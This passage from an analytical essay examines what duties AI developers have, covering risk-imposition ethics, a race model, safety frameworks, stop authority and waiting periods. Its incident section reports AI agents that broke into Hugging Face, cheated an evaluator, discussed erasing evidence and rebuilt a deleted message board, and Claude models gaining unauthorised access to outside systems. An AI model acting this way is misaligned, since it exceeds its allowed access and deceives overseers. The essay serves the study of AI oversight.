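An AI's goals are one source of the danger, so reasonable care has to include work on them. This leaves open whether anyone may build such AI at all. Klotz complains that people who discuss how to align AI with human values usually skip that question and assume the answer is yes. If no reasonable amount of care would make the risk acceptable, a builder could fulfil the duty only by not building.

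### Whether it wrongs people to put them at risk

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares a company about to release a powerful AI model to a taxi driver who asks the family in his car whether he should jump the gap in a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. In the company's case, nobody knows the probability of disaster, far more is at stake, and the people at risk aren't asked. Häggström thinks all three differences call for more restraint from the company. His example was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 without a catastrophe, but that outcome doesn't show that the decision to release it was right.

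Utilitarianism, which judges an act by the total good and harm it does, doesn't explain why the driver should ask. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that utilitarianism makes no moral distinction between taking a risk oneself and imposing the same risk on someone else for the same gain. Most people do make that distinction, and would let a mountaineer risk her own life for the view but not her neighbour's.

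A right not to be put at risk would explain the distinction, but it seems to forbid too much. Driving to the shops slightly endangers pedestrians, so if people had a right against every risk, nobody could drive. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Decker uses it against critics of AI in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that people who believe in such duties could hardly oppose general-purpose AI without hypocrisy, because it may harm nobody and they already accept other activities that endanger third parties.

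One reply is that the right applies only above some threshold. According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson sets his threshold for halting AI development at a 2% chance of extinction, and calls it his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because if every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

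Another reply permits risky activities as long as the people who run them compensate those they harm. Endörfer thinks compensation can play an important part in a compromise, since banning every highly beneficial but risky activity would mean giving up a great deal. But nobody could pay compensation after human extinction, and no company could afford it after a catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems with both replies and concludes that the right seems doomed unless somebody can say where the threshold lies.

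Perhaps the threshold should depend on how normal a harm would be rather than how probable it is, a distinction Smith (2024) draws in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*. Roughly, a harm is abnormal if it would need some special explanation. If I drive carefully to the shops and kill a pedestrian, something odd must have happened, such as a sudden brake failure. If I fire a revolver with a million chambers and one bullet at a stranger, death is very unlikely but would need no special explanation. Faulty goals in an AI look more like the revolver case if Christiano is right that current training produces models that chase high scores and cheat to get them, because faulty goals would then be an ordinary result of training.

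In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, one that holds unless overridden. An equitable system of risk-taking overrides this right if it works to the advantage of each person exposed. Driving plausibly passes this test, since pedestrians also rely on ambulances and deliveries, and many of them drive. This answers Decker's charge of hypocrisy, because one can accept the dangers of the road and still object to a risk that fails the test.

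Whether advanced AI is a good gamble for someone depends partly on their age. Suppose it has a 10% chance of killing everyone immediately, and otherwise adds five years to every life. An old woman with 10 years left would then have 13.5 years on average, so the gamble favours her. A child with 75 years left would have only 72. The gamble fails Hansson's test because it leaves the child worse off, even though some people would be sensible to accept it.

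Whether people could accept the risk also depends on when we ask. Contractualists hold that an action must be justifiable to each person it affects, and *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) discusses whether to judge this before or after the outcome is known. Everyone may have reason to accept a vaccine that kills one patient in a million, but the patient who dies has a complaint afterwards. After extinction, everyone would have that complaint. To justify the risk, a builder can appeal only to what people had reason to accept beforehand, and the child had no reason to accept it.

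People can agree to a risk that doesn't favour them, but it is hard to see how eight billion people could. Häggström points out that giving everyone a veto, like the one patients have over their own treatment, would stop large projects, but that without one some people would bear the risk without consenting. He instead wants well-informed voters to give democratic consent in elections where AI risk is a central issue, and says that nothing like this exists now.

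Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish three roles a person can have in a risk: deciding on it, benefiting from it and being exposed to it. They borrow the term "domination" from political theory to describe cases where a decision harms people who had no say in it. The head of an AI company has all three roles, while most people are exposed and may benefit but don't decide. Company leaders would die too if the disaster happened, which may show that they are sincere, but it doesn't give them permission to risk anyone else's life.

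Builders have rights as well. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) argues that an ethics of risk must consider the people whose actions create a risk as well as the people exposed to it. Under this argument, builders must therefore take reasonable care but don't have to remove every risk.

### What builders could foresee

A person is reckless if she knows about a risk and doesn't take adequate precautions, and negligent if she fails to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) applies this distinction to AI developers and concludes that they must test their systems extensively before release to avoid negligence.

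The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-known case to test this on. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) places it in a series of events that began in May. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, cheated an evaluator and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems, although no human directed the individual steps. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, some about how to cheat and how to erase the evidence.

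OpenAI erased the message board the agents used to communicate and rebuilt the service that had hosted it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the agents had set up another board a few days after testing resumed. The company's engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

OpenAI limited its agents' access to the network, so it foresaw that they might reach something they shouldn't. It may not have foreseen an attack on this scale, but a duty of care rarely depends on foreseeing the details. Someone who leaves a loaded gun where children play can be negligent without knowing which child will pick it up. From May onwards, OpenAI had evidence that the limits weren't working. Whether its engineers were negligent over the next two months depends on how unusual the traffic looked compared with everything else they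 had to check, and hindsight probably makes the warning seem clearer than it was.

How much a developer can foresee also depends on how thoroughly it investigates. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations. It could have searched at least some of those records earlier. The duty has to include investigating, because otherwise a developer could escape it by staying ignorant.

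Someone could foresee a break-in at one company without foreseeing the end of humanity. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly, which concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. The panel was pointing out a lack of evidence, not predicting a catastrophe.

But the heads of the leading companies can hardly claim they never considered the larger risk. In 2023 Amodei put it at 10 to 25%, and he, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter on extinction risk from AI, as Häggström recounts. So if their precautions are inadequate, the appropriate charge is recklessness.

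A well-grounded suspicion of danger can be reason enough for a developer to take care, even if nobody has proved the danger is real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains why a practical decision may need less proof than a scientific claim. Scientists set a high standard of evidence to avoid announcing an effect that doesn't exist. But if an aircraft engine may have a serious defect, it is better to delay the flight, even if the engine turns out to be sound, than to take off with a defective one.

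### Who is best placed to reduce the risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should deal with the risks of AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. It had three rounds, from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. It covered 24 risks, and experts mostly rated only those they knew about. For each risk they rated, experts scored how responsible seven groups, from developers to the affected public, were for addressing it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily).

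The study's experts gave developers of general-purpose AI median responsibility scores of 4 to 5 for nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, which the study treated as one group, also received 4 to 5 for most risks. The affected public received only 2 to 3 for most risks, although the experts judged them and AI users the most vulnerable. One expert gave developers the highest rating because they choose a model's design and critical settings. Another thought governments had even more responsibility than private companies.

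This only partly supports the third premise, because the experts ranked governments alongside developers. The scores are also ambiguous, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, ability and causal influence but asked for one score. A 5 could mean that developers are able to fix the problem, that they cause it, or that they ought to deal with it. If experts gave high scores because they already believed developers had a duty, using the scores as evidence for that duty would be circular.

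The sample has limits too, since some experts nominated themselves and only nine reported working at a frontier AI company. Saeri and colleagues add that the disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, so more data wouldn't resolve them.

The argument requires only that developers can do things nobody else can, not that they are better placed than everyone else. A developer chooses what to reward in training, sees the model before any outsider, and can stop a run halfway through. A government can order a company to do these things, but it can't do them itself. Two people can also have a duty concerning the same danger. If a child is drowning in front of a parent and a lifeguard, the lifeguard's presence doesn't release the parent from the duty to help. In practice, each may wait for the other, and Saeri and colleagues warn that when many share a responsibility, it can end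 up being held by nobody.

### How much care is reasonable

A well-known American legal test of reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion on who should pay for the loss of a barge. The barge had broken loose in New York harbour in January 1944, hit a tanker and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore. Under Hand's formula, a person is negligent if she omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Keeping a man on board in working hours would have been a small burden compared with the risk of losing a barge and its cargo in a crowded harbour.

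A precaution seldom removes a risk completely, so *P* should be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability. Suppose that delaying a model for extra tests would cost its developer $5 billion and might prevent the death of all 8 billion people. If we value each life at $1 million, the loss comes to $8 quadrillion. The developer therefore has a duty to delay if doing so reduces the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 1.6 million ($5 billion divided by $8 quadrillion).

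This standard depends on figures that are disputed or unknown, so it may be harder to meet than it looks. American government agencies usually value a life at more than $10 million, which would lower the required reduction to less than 1 in 16 million. The burden of delay matters more, because it falls on other people who have to wait for the benefits as well as on the developer. If an advanced AI would have saved 300,000 lives during the delay, as in the earlier example about Andreessen's argument, those lives add $300 billion to the burden at $1 million each. The delay must then reduce the risk by about 1 in 26,000, roughly sixty times the original requirement.

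The biggest uncertainty is how likely a catastrophe is. Saeri and colleagues' experts put the chance of one from AI with dangerous capabilities at 21.5% within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. They counted anything above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Neither set of figures estimates the chance of extinction, but they show how much informed people can disagree.

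The table shows whether the delay is worthwhile if the extra tests reduce the risk of extinction by a thousandth of its original level.

| Risk of extinction without the delay | Reduction from the delay | Worth it, counting only the developer's $5 billion? | Worth it, counting 300,000 deaths as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.35% | about 1 in 286,000 | Yes | No |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10 million | No | No |

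The thousandth is a guess, and nobody has measured how much a month of testing reduces the risk of extinction. The delay could even increase the risk if it lets a more dangerous competitor get ahead.

Even when people agree on the figures, some distrust calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he declines to condemn the risk on this basis alone, because decision theorists still disagree about whether such calculations are valid.

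The formula also adds up everyone's gains and losses regardless of who bears them. Anyone who accepts Hansson's right would treat the formula as a minimum requirement, since a risk can meet it and still work against the child with 75 years ahead of her. The formula is more useful for showing which facts the builder ought to investigate than for reaching a verdict.

### A model of the race

Developers most often reply that if they stop, someone worse will build the AI instead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to create the first powerful AI, which helps us see what this excuse assumes.

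Each team in the model has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

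When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each of *n* teams chooses a safety of *μ*/(*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is enmity. Two teams with an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 1.5 would each choose a safety of 0.75, so the chance of disaster would be 25%.

Neither team has a reason to change its level of safety. If one cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.0067. Winning is worth 0.75 to it, so it gains 0.005. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, so it also loses 0.005, which cancels the gain.

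The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 1.5:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 75% | 30% |

In these cases, more teams make disaster more likely, except when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the risk.

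Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. A team that learns it is weak drops precautions to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level can't exceed its lead, because otherwise the runner-up could overtake it by dropping its own precautions. Developers publish benchmark scores, so the real race may be closest to the bottom row. This gives some support to Anthropic's decision to redact METR's report, but only where the redactions hide capabilities. The model doesn't cover what happens when teams learn about each other's precautions.

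In *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter objects that a team may need some safety just to make its AI work, which would make racing less dangerous than the model suggests. The commenter also suggests adding a government regulator. But the model may understate the danger, because it assumes any team can achieve complete safety by going more slowly, and nobody knows how to make a superhuman system completely safe.

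### When the excuse holds

The model supports the excuse less than one might expect. In the example with a 25% chance of disaster, suppose one team switches to complete safety while the other's safety level stays at 0.75. The careful team's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 35%, which leaves it slightly worse off by its own standards. But only the other team can now cause a disaster, so the overall chance of one falls to about 16%. If the careful team leaves the race altogether, the other team has no competitor and so no reason to skimp on safety.

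However, all the teams in the model are equally responsible, whereas developers who use this excuse claim that the others are worse. Suppose a careful builder has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it finishes first, and its rival has a 30% chance. If the careful builder leaves, the risk is 30%. If it stays and has a 40% chance of winning, the risk falls to 22%, so it is right to stay. But its presence may make the rival hurry. If that raises the rival's risk to 45%, the overall risk becomes 31%, slightly higher than if the careful builder had left.

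The excuse therefore holds only if the rival would go ahead anyway, would be more dangerous than the careful builder, and wouldn't become much more reckless because of the competition. These are factual claims, and a builder who relies on them owes the public some evidence.

Builders' opinions of each other are poor evidence of who is safest. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and later xAI distrusted OpenAI. All of them may have been sincere, but at most one of the four companies can be the safest. In the model, with *μ* at 1.5, enmity at 1 and no team's capability known, increasing the number of teams from one to four raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 62.5%. Each newcomer would have to be much safer than the existing teams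 to make up for that increase.

Coxon is one of the few people who can compare two of these companies from the inside. Thompson reports that he left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, but when he resigned he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He is only one witness, and he didn't say that the two were equally bad.

Developers create some of the pressure they cite. Rosenbacke and colleagues quote an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. They argue that investors who have bet on speed will not let the companies slow down. They may be right, but a company that signs such agreements while warning of catastrophe has chosen to make stopping harder, so it can't fairly present the pressure as outside its control.

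Even when competition is a sound excuse, it only justifies taking part. A surgeon may be right to operate because the only other surgeon available is drunk, but she still has to wash her hands. Similarly, a developer that enters the race to keep out a more careless one has to actually be more careful, or it loses its justification for entering. Many precautions also do little to weaken a developer's competitive position. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that publishing who has the power to stop its systems need not slow a company down or reveal what its models can do.

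Häggström accepts that "if we don't do it, then someone else will" helps to explain why companies race, but he denies that this automatically excuses them. He likens this reasoning to always choosing betrayal in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The comparison suggests a way to test whether a developer offers the excuse sincerely, since one that races only because others do should want an agreement that would let everybody stop. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several forms such an agreement could take, including a promise by rival developers to pause if a model crosses certain safety thresholds. The companies' recent requests for binding rules count in their favour, provided they would accept rules that would make them lose their lead.

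OpenAI made a promise of this sort in its Charter, which Felstead quotes. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building general-purpose AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. Unlike most who use competition as an excuse, OpenAI names a situation in which the excuse would no longer apply. But the wording leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is safety-conscious, and a company founded out of distrust of a rival may never decide that one is.

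Independent assessors could provide better evidence by running the same safety tests on every leading developer's models, which would show whether the developers who call themselves careful are. Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run by at least six weeks is also a small test of the argument that one company's restraint only lets someone worse take the lead. That argument will be harder to make if Anthropic's competitors go no faster and take no more risks as a result of the delay.

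## What treating safety as part of the work requires in practice

A duty to take reasonable care doesn't specify what an engineer should build or which tests to run. In 2001, Yudkowsky described in unusual detail what a project should do, depending on what it was trying to create.

He distinguished between the structure of an AI's goal system and its content. The structure is the set of mechanisms by which the AI holds, doubts and corrects its goals. The content is what the AI has learned about which outcomes are good or bad.

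He thought a project to build a self-improving AI and take it past the human level should put in as much of both as a mind of that intelligence could usefully hold, which he called "supersaturated Friendliness". Such a project would build its safeguards at least two steps before it needed them, and would pursue the last 10% of the functionality even though that takes 90% of the effort. The Singularity Institute held itself to this standard because its declared purpose was to create such an AI.

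He asked less of companies. Their safety work should be in proportion to how well their AI can improve itself, how intelligent it is and will probably become, and how much computing power it uses. Even a company whose AI had a serious chance of passing the human level needed to build the structure only one step ahead of need, and it could include just the 10% of the content that provides 90% of the benefit. A company may have good reason not to want a more scrupulous AI, because few chief executives would buy a data-mining program that objects to layoffs.

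The main aim of this lighter standard was to keep later safeguards possible. If a program derives everything it does from one explicit set of goals, programmers can later turn some of those goals into independent drives. Combining independent drives into one set of goals is much harder, so he advised companies to start with the unified design even when their current product was harmless.

Today's leading developers are companies, but they expect to build superhuman AI, so it isn't obvious which standard applies to them. The stricter one fits Yudkowsky's reasoning better, because the danger comes from what the system may become, which doesn't depend on whether its builder has customers.

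### Which safeguard is needed when

The timetable starts when an AI could resist changes to its goals, or could work out that resisting would serve its current goals. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its goals as uncertain before then. It would treat the goal in its memory as a best estimate of what it ought to pursue, and its programmers' statements as evidence about the right goal. It would also believe that the programmers usually know better than it does.

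Omohundro's chess-playing AI resists correction because it has no doubt that chess is what matters. An AI that allows for the possibility that its goal may be mistaken has a reason to accept correction, because correction could fix the mistake.

Yudkowsky suggested using a typing error to teach an AI that its programmers can make mistakes. A programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects the spelling. An AI that understands the correction has learned that what a programmer types can differ from what she means. Later it can learn that she also makes mistakes in her thinking, such as basing a decision on a factual error.

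To find such mistakes, the AI needs to know something about how people reason about morality, including the principles they use to choose between moral beliefs, such as consistency and lack of bias. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to have this knowledge by the time its decisions depended on why it should trust what its programmers said about goals.

The most abstract safeguard is for an AI that understands its own design and could have a philosophical crisis. It might conclude, for example, that goals it got from humans have no authority. By then it should be able to consider whether its whole goal system, not just one goal, rests on an error. If the programmers decide that they used the wrong theory from the start, the AI should be able to agree and rewrite itself accordingly. He wanted all of this working and tested by the time an AI had any real general intelligence.

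By that timetable, the developers of today's general-purpose models are already late. But they can't install these parts in a trained network, so they describe the behaviour they want and train for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct on 14 September 2026 that forbids its models to resist correction or shutdown, expand their scope without authorisation, adopt goals nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. Anthropic's published rules for its models also forbid resisting shutdown.

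These rules cover much of what the uncertain goals of 2001 were supposed to achieve, but they are more cautious. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would do the right thing even if all its programmers had the goal wrong, whereas Microsoft's rule requires the model to leave the goal to its programmers. That caution makes sense while nobody can check whether a model's moral judgement is good. But neither company can yet confirm that its training has produced a model that will follow the rules under pressure.

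### A counter for runaway improvement

Yudkowsky also wanted precautions against an unplanned burst of self-improvement. As soon as such a burst was even remotely possible, the AI should know where to look for further guidance and do nothing drastic until things had settled down.

One of his precautions was an "improvements counter", which counts the changes the AI has made to itself that no programmer has reviewed. In his example, the AI stops improving itself when the count reaches 50,000, and the whole system shuts down at 51,000.

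Suppose the AI normally makes 1,000 unreviewed improvements a day. Its programmers could ignore it for 50 days before the counter reached its limit of 50,000, so the limit wouldn't interfere with ordinary work. If the AI suddenly started making 10,000 improvements an hour, it would reach the limit in five hours, perhaps while everyone was asleep. The shutdown at 51,000 matters only if the first stop fails, and at that rate it would come six minutes later.

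This device is attractive because nobody has to understand what the AI is doing or recognise an emergency. The programmers choose the limit in advance, when they are calm. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading after prices move by a set amount, an example that Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend to AI developers.

Yudkowsky admitted that the counter measures the number of improvements, not their quality. If an AI made 49,999 trivial changes and then one that transformed it, each would count the same. Lowering the limit doesn't solve this, since the transforming change might come first. So the counter helps against a fast series of small steps but gives little protection against the single radical insight that people in the 2003 debate feared.

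### Thresholds, tests and safety cases

Developers now usually start with a frontier safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published one since the 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul.

The central part of a good framework is a set of if-then rules. A developer might decide that if a model can carry out a month-long research project unaided, then no model may change the training code without a person's approval, and the company must be able to protect the weights from professional spies. The "if" is a capability threshold, and the developer runs tests to find out whether a model has crossed it. If a model has crossed it and the safeguards aren't ready, the developer should stop training or using the model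 until they are.

Stelling and colleagues want developers to state first how much risk they will accept, as a probability and a severity, and then to explain why the required safeguards would keep the risk below that level. They also want thresholds to include a margin, because an ability can appear sooner than expected. METR's finding that Anthropic's models may already have crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July shows why the margin matters, since the people in charge may not know whether a model has crossed a threshold.

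Yudkowsky advised staying one step ahead of need. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023, to define the safeguards for each level of danger before it built models at the level below. By May 2025 that promise was no longer in its policy, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

Companies need to test a model before they use it internally, not just before they sell it. According to Rediff, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said that developers' internal models are sometimes weeks or a couple of months ahead of what the public knows about, and may be the most dangerous because they are the most capable. If a company tests only before release, the model may already have written some of its successor's training tasks by the time the company finds a fault.

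Testing can be dangerous too, as Hugging Face discovered. A test in which an agent is told to attack software needs containment at least as good as the developer would want for the finished product.

Before a large training run, a developer can go further and prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A test result is only one piece of evidence in such a case. The developer also has to say what the result proves and what would make the conclusion wrong. Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that developers typically use:

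- The model is unable to do the harmful thing. A developer might show that it fails every task in a set that any attacker would have to complete.
- The model may be able to do it, but safeguards would prevent the harm. A developer might show that monitors catch nearly every attempt when testers deliberately instruct the model to misbehave.
- The model is unlikely to try, because its goals are good.

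The argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm gets weaker as models improve, and it fails if a model hides what it can do. The argument that safeguards will prevent harm depends on containment, and OpenAI's wasn't good enough in July. Developers therefore increasingly have to rely on the argument that the model won't try to cause harm, which is the hardest to support because they can't reliably tell what goals their training has produced. A developer could use all three arguments together, but if the same model can defeat both the tests and the monitors, they could fail together.

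A case is even harder to make before training, because the model doesn't exist yet. The developer can extrapolate from smaller models, describe what it intends to reward, commit to pausing for tests at set points during the run, and show that its security is ready. These steps don't prove that the finished model will be safe, but they require the developer to write down its predictions before it knows the results.

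Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and wants governments to be able to block either step. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, supports both ideas in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) but doubts that safety cases should set the pace of development at present. He thinks the science of assessing these risks is so immature that any decision to block a model will depend on disputed judgement calls. He sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

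A cap is easier to measure, but like the improvements counter, it doesn't distinguish harmless advances from dangerous ones. A developer could observe a cap and still prepare safety cases, so the disagreement matters mostly for deciding which of the two should be grounds for stopping a project.

### Someone who can look, and someone who can stop

A safety case is easy to pass if only its author reads it. An embedded evaluator can see more than a tester who receives a finished model for two weeks, including how staff choose the tests, what they said about a surprising result, and whether the safeguards in the published policy are running.

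Rediff reports that Sellitto said Anthropic is working with METR and with firms such as the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. OpenAI promised in September to do the same. According to thezvi, the companies have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee would see, because they have trade secrets to protect and full access is expensive and annoying to provide. Some restriction is reasonable, since an evaluator doesn't need every detail of a training method to judge whether the monitors work. But if the company alone decides what to hold back, the evaluator can't know whether the missing material would have changed her conclusion.

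Evaluators can investigate and warn, but most of them can't stop anything. *Who Can Say No?*, an October 2026 paper by Rosenbacke and colleagues, addresses this limitation. It defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action while stopping can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for it if they fail to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people are losing control of AI because organisations gradually delegate it away until nobody is in a position to say no, not because machines are seizing it.

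They want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public. The first is who inside the organisation can reject a decision and who is accountable for approving it. The second is who outside the organisation checks the decision and what they can do if they disagree. The third is what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

Companies are good at giving empty answers to such questions, so the paper also sets a test. A real answer names a person, gives the date the arrangement took effect, includes a number that someone else can measure, and describes a stop that the organisation has used or has tested in front of independent observers. An organisation that has never used or tested a stop should say so.

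The statement "We have robust governance processes for responsible deployment" fails every part of the test. A developer would pass if it could write something like "Since 1 March, Maria Lopez has been able to halt any training run. She has reviewed 40 decisions, six of which changed after a challenge, and in June her staff stopped a run in eleven minutes while outside observers watched." Readers can see that the second answer is more informative without knowing how the model works.

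Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of stops. They compare a badly designed measure to one that leads a surgeon to refuse the sickest patients to keep his death rate down. A developer judged on how rarely it stops would have a similar reason to avoid looking for problems, so the number of stops shouldn't be treated as a score.

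Their main practical proposal is to record every consequential decision before anyone acts on it. The record includes who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether it was still possible to stop or undo it. Later, someone adds what happened. "Consequential" has to cover more than the release of a model, because by then hundreds of smaller decisions, including which incidents staff classed as minor, may have made the release almost inevitable.

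The public would see the decision-maker's name, but only an outside supervisor would see the names of those who objected. This would protect a junior engineer who objects. Similarly, any worker on a Toyota production line may pull a cord to stop the line without being punished.

Recording who is responsible for a decision doesn't ensure good judgment, and it could make that person a scapegoat. Rosenbacke and colleagues try to prevent scapegoating by having any later review judge the decision rather than its outcome. Someone who weighed the evidence and answered the warnings in writing can then use the record to defend herself if she was unlucky. They also accept that authority to stop a system is useless if the technical means of stopping it don't work. For example, naming someone responsible for the message board wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents from rebuilding it.

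The evidence for the proposal is indirect. The paper compares it with fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to missile inspections, and finds that almost all began with one party adopting a single rule without waiting for the others. This is a good reason to think developers could start now. It doesn't show how much safer they would be, because mechanisms that failed early are less likely to be remembered and included in the comparison.

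### Waiting periods

The paper also proposes that developers publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. A waiting period, which is a fixed time before a newly trained model may help build its successors, directly affects the build time.

As an experiment, Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before applying it to research aimed at making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei proposes an initial compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, which a government agency could extend.

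To see what such waits might do, suppose training a model takes 60 days and each model has to help build the next, so work on the next can't start until the wait is over.

| Waiting period | Days from one model to the next | Generations a year | Extra time for six generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 6.1 | None |
| 14 days | 74 | 4.9 | 84 days |
| 60 days | 120 | 3.0 | 360 days |
| 90 days | 150 | 2.4 | 540 days |

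The 60 days are an assumption. If training took 180 days, a 14-day wait would make much less difference, reducing generations per year from about 2.0 to 1.9.

Häggström reaches the same 84 days by similar reasoning. He supposes that Anthropic will lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations, an assumption he considers optimistic, and concludes that the company is offering humanity less than three extra months. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

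But even these figures are probably too high, because staff continue their research during the wait using the previous model, which may be nearly as good. If the new model would make research 10% faster, 60 days of work with the old one achieve as much as about 55 days with the new one, so the wait delays the developer by only five or six days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same wait delays the developer by 30 days. A waiting period therefore slows research most when a new model is a large improvement on the last. This is an advantage over the improvements counter, which doesn't take quality into account.

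Gould and Bostock (2026) worked through this effect in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. For earlier milestones, Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

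These estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because they come from the same group's model. Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. He also generously assumed that the wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, whereas Amodei's proposed rule would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer might avoid much of the delay by making many upgrades that are each too small to count as significant.

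Gould and Bostock quote Amodei, who hoped in September that slowing the pace could gain an extra year or two. By their estimate, his proposed waiting period would provide only a third of a year, so he would need other measures to get the rest. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run adds only two or three days by Lifland's estimate, though he thinks his model slightly understates the gain.

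A waiting period also gives people time to look for faults in a model before it can pass them on. For that purpose, the length of the wait should depend on how long checking takes. OpenAI's engineers noticed strange traffic in May and understood it in July. METR spent about eleven weeks at Anthropic, though it was assessing the company's speed rather than the faults of a single model. If serious checks take roughly that long, 14 days is far too short and 90 days is about enough.

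Publishing both of the times that Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for would make this easy to see. Suppose a developer trains a model every 60 days and its one safety team needs 90 days to check each model. After a year the developer has built six models and the team has checked four. If the developer waits 14 days before using each model for research, it produces a new model every 74 days, and the team still falls behind. With a 60-day wait the team keeps up, but the developer starts using each model 30 days before the check is finished. The wait has to be at least 90 days for the team to finish first. A second team would clear the backlog, but it wouldn't allow a shorter wait if each check still took 90 days.

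### How the published frameworks score

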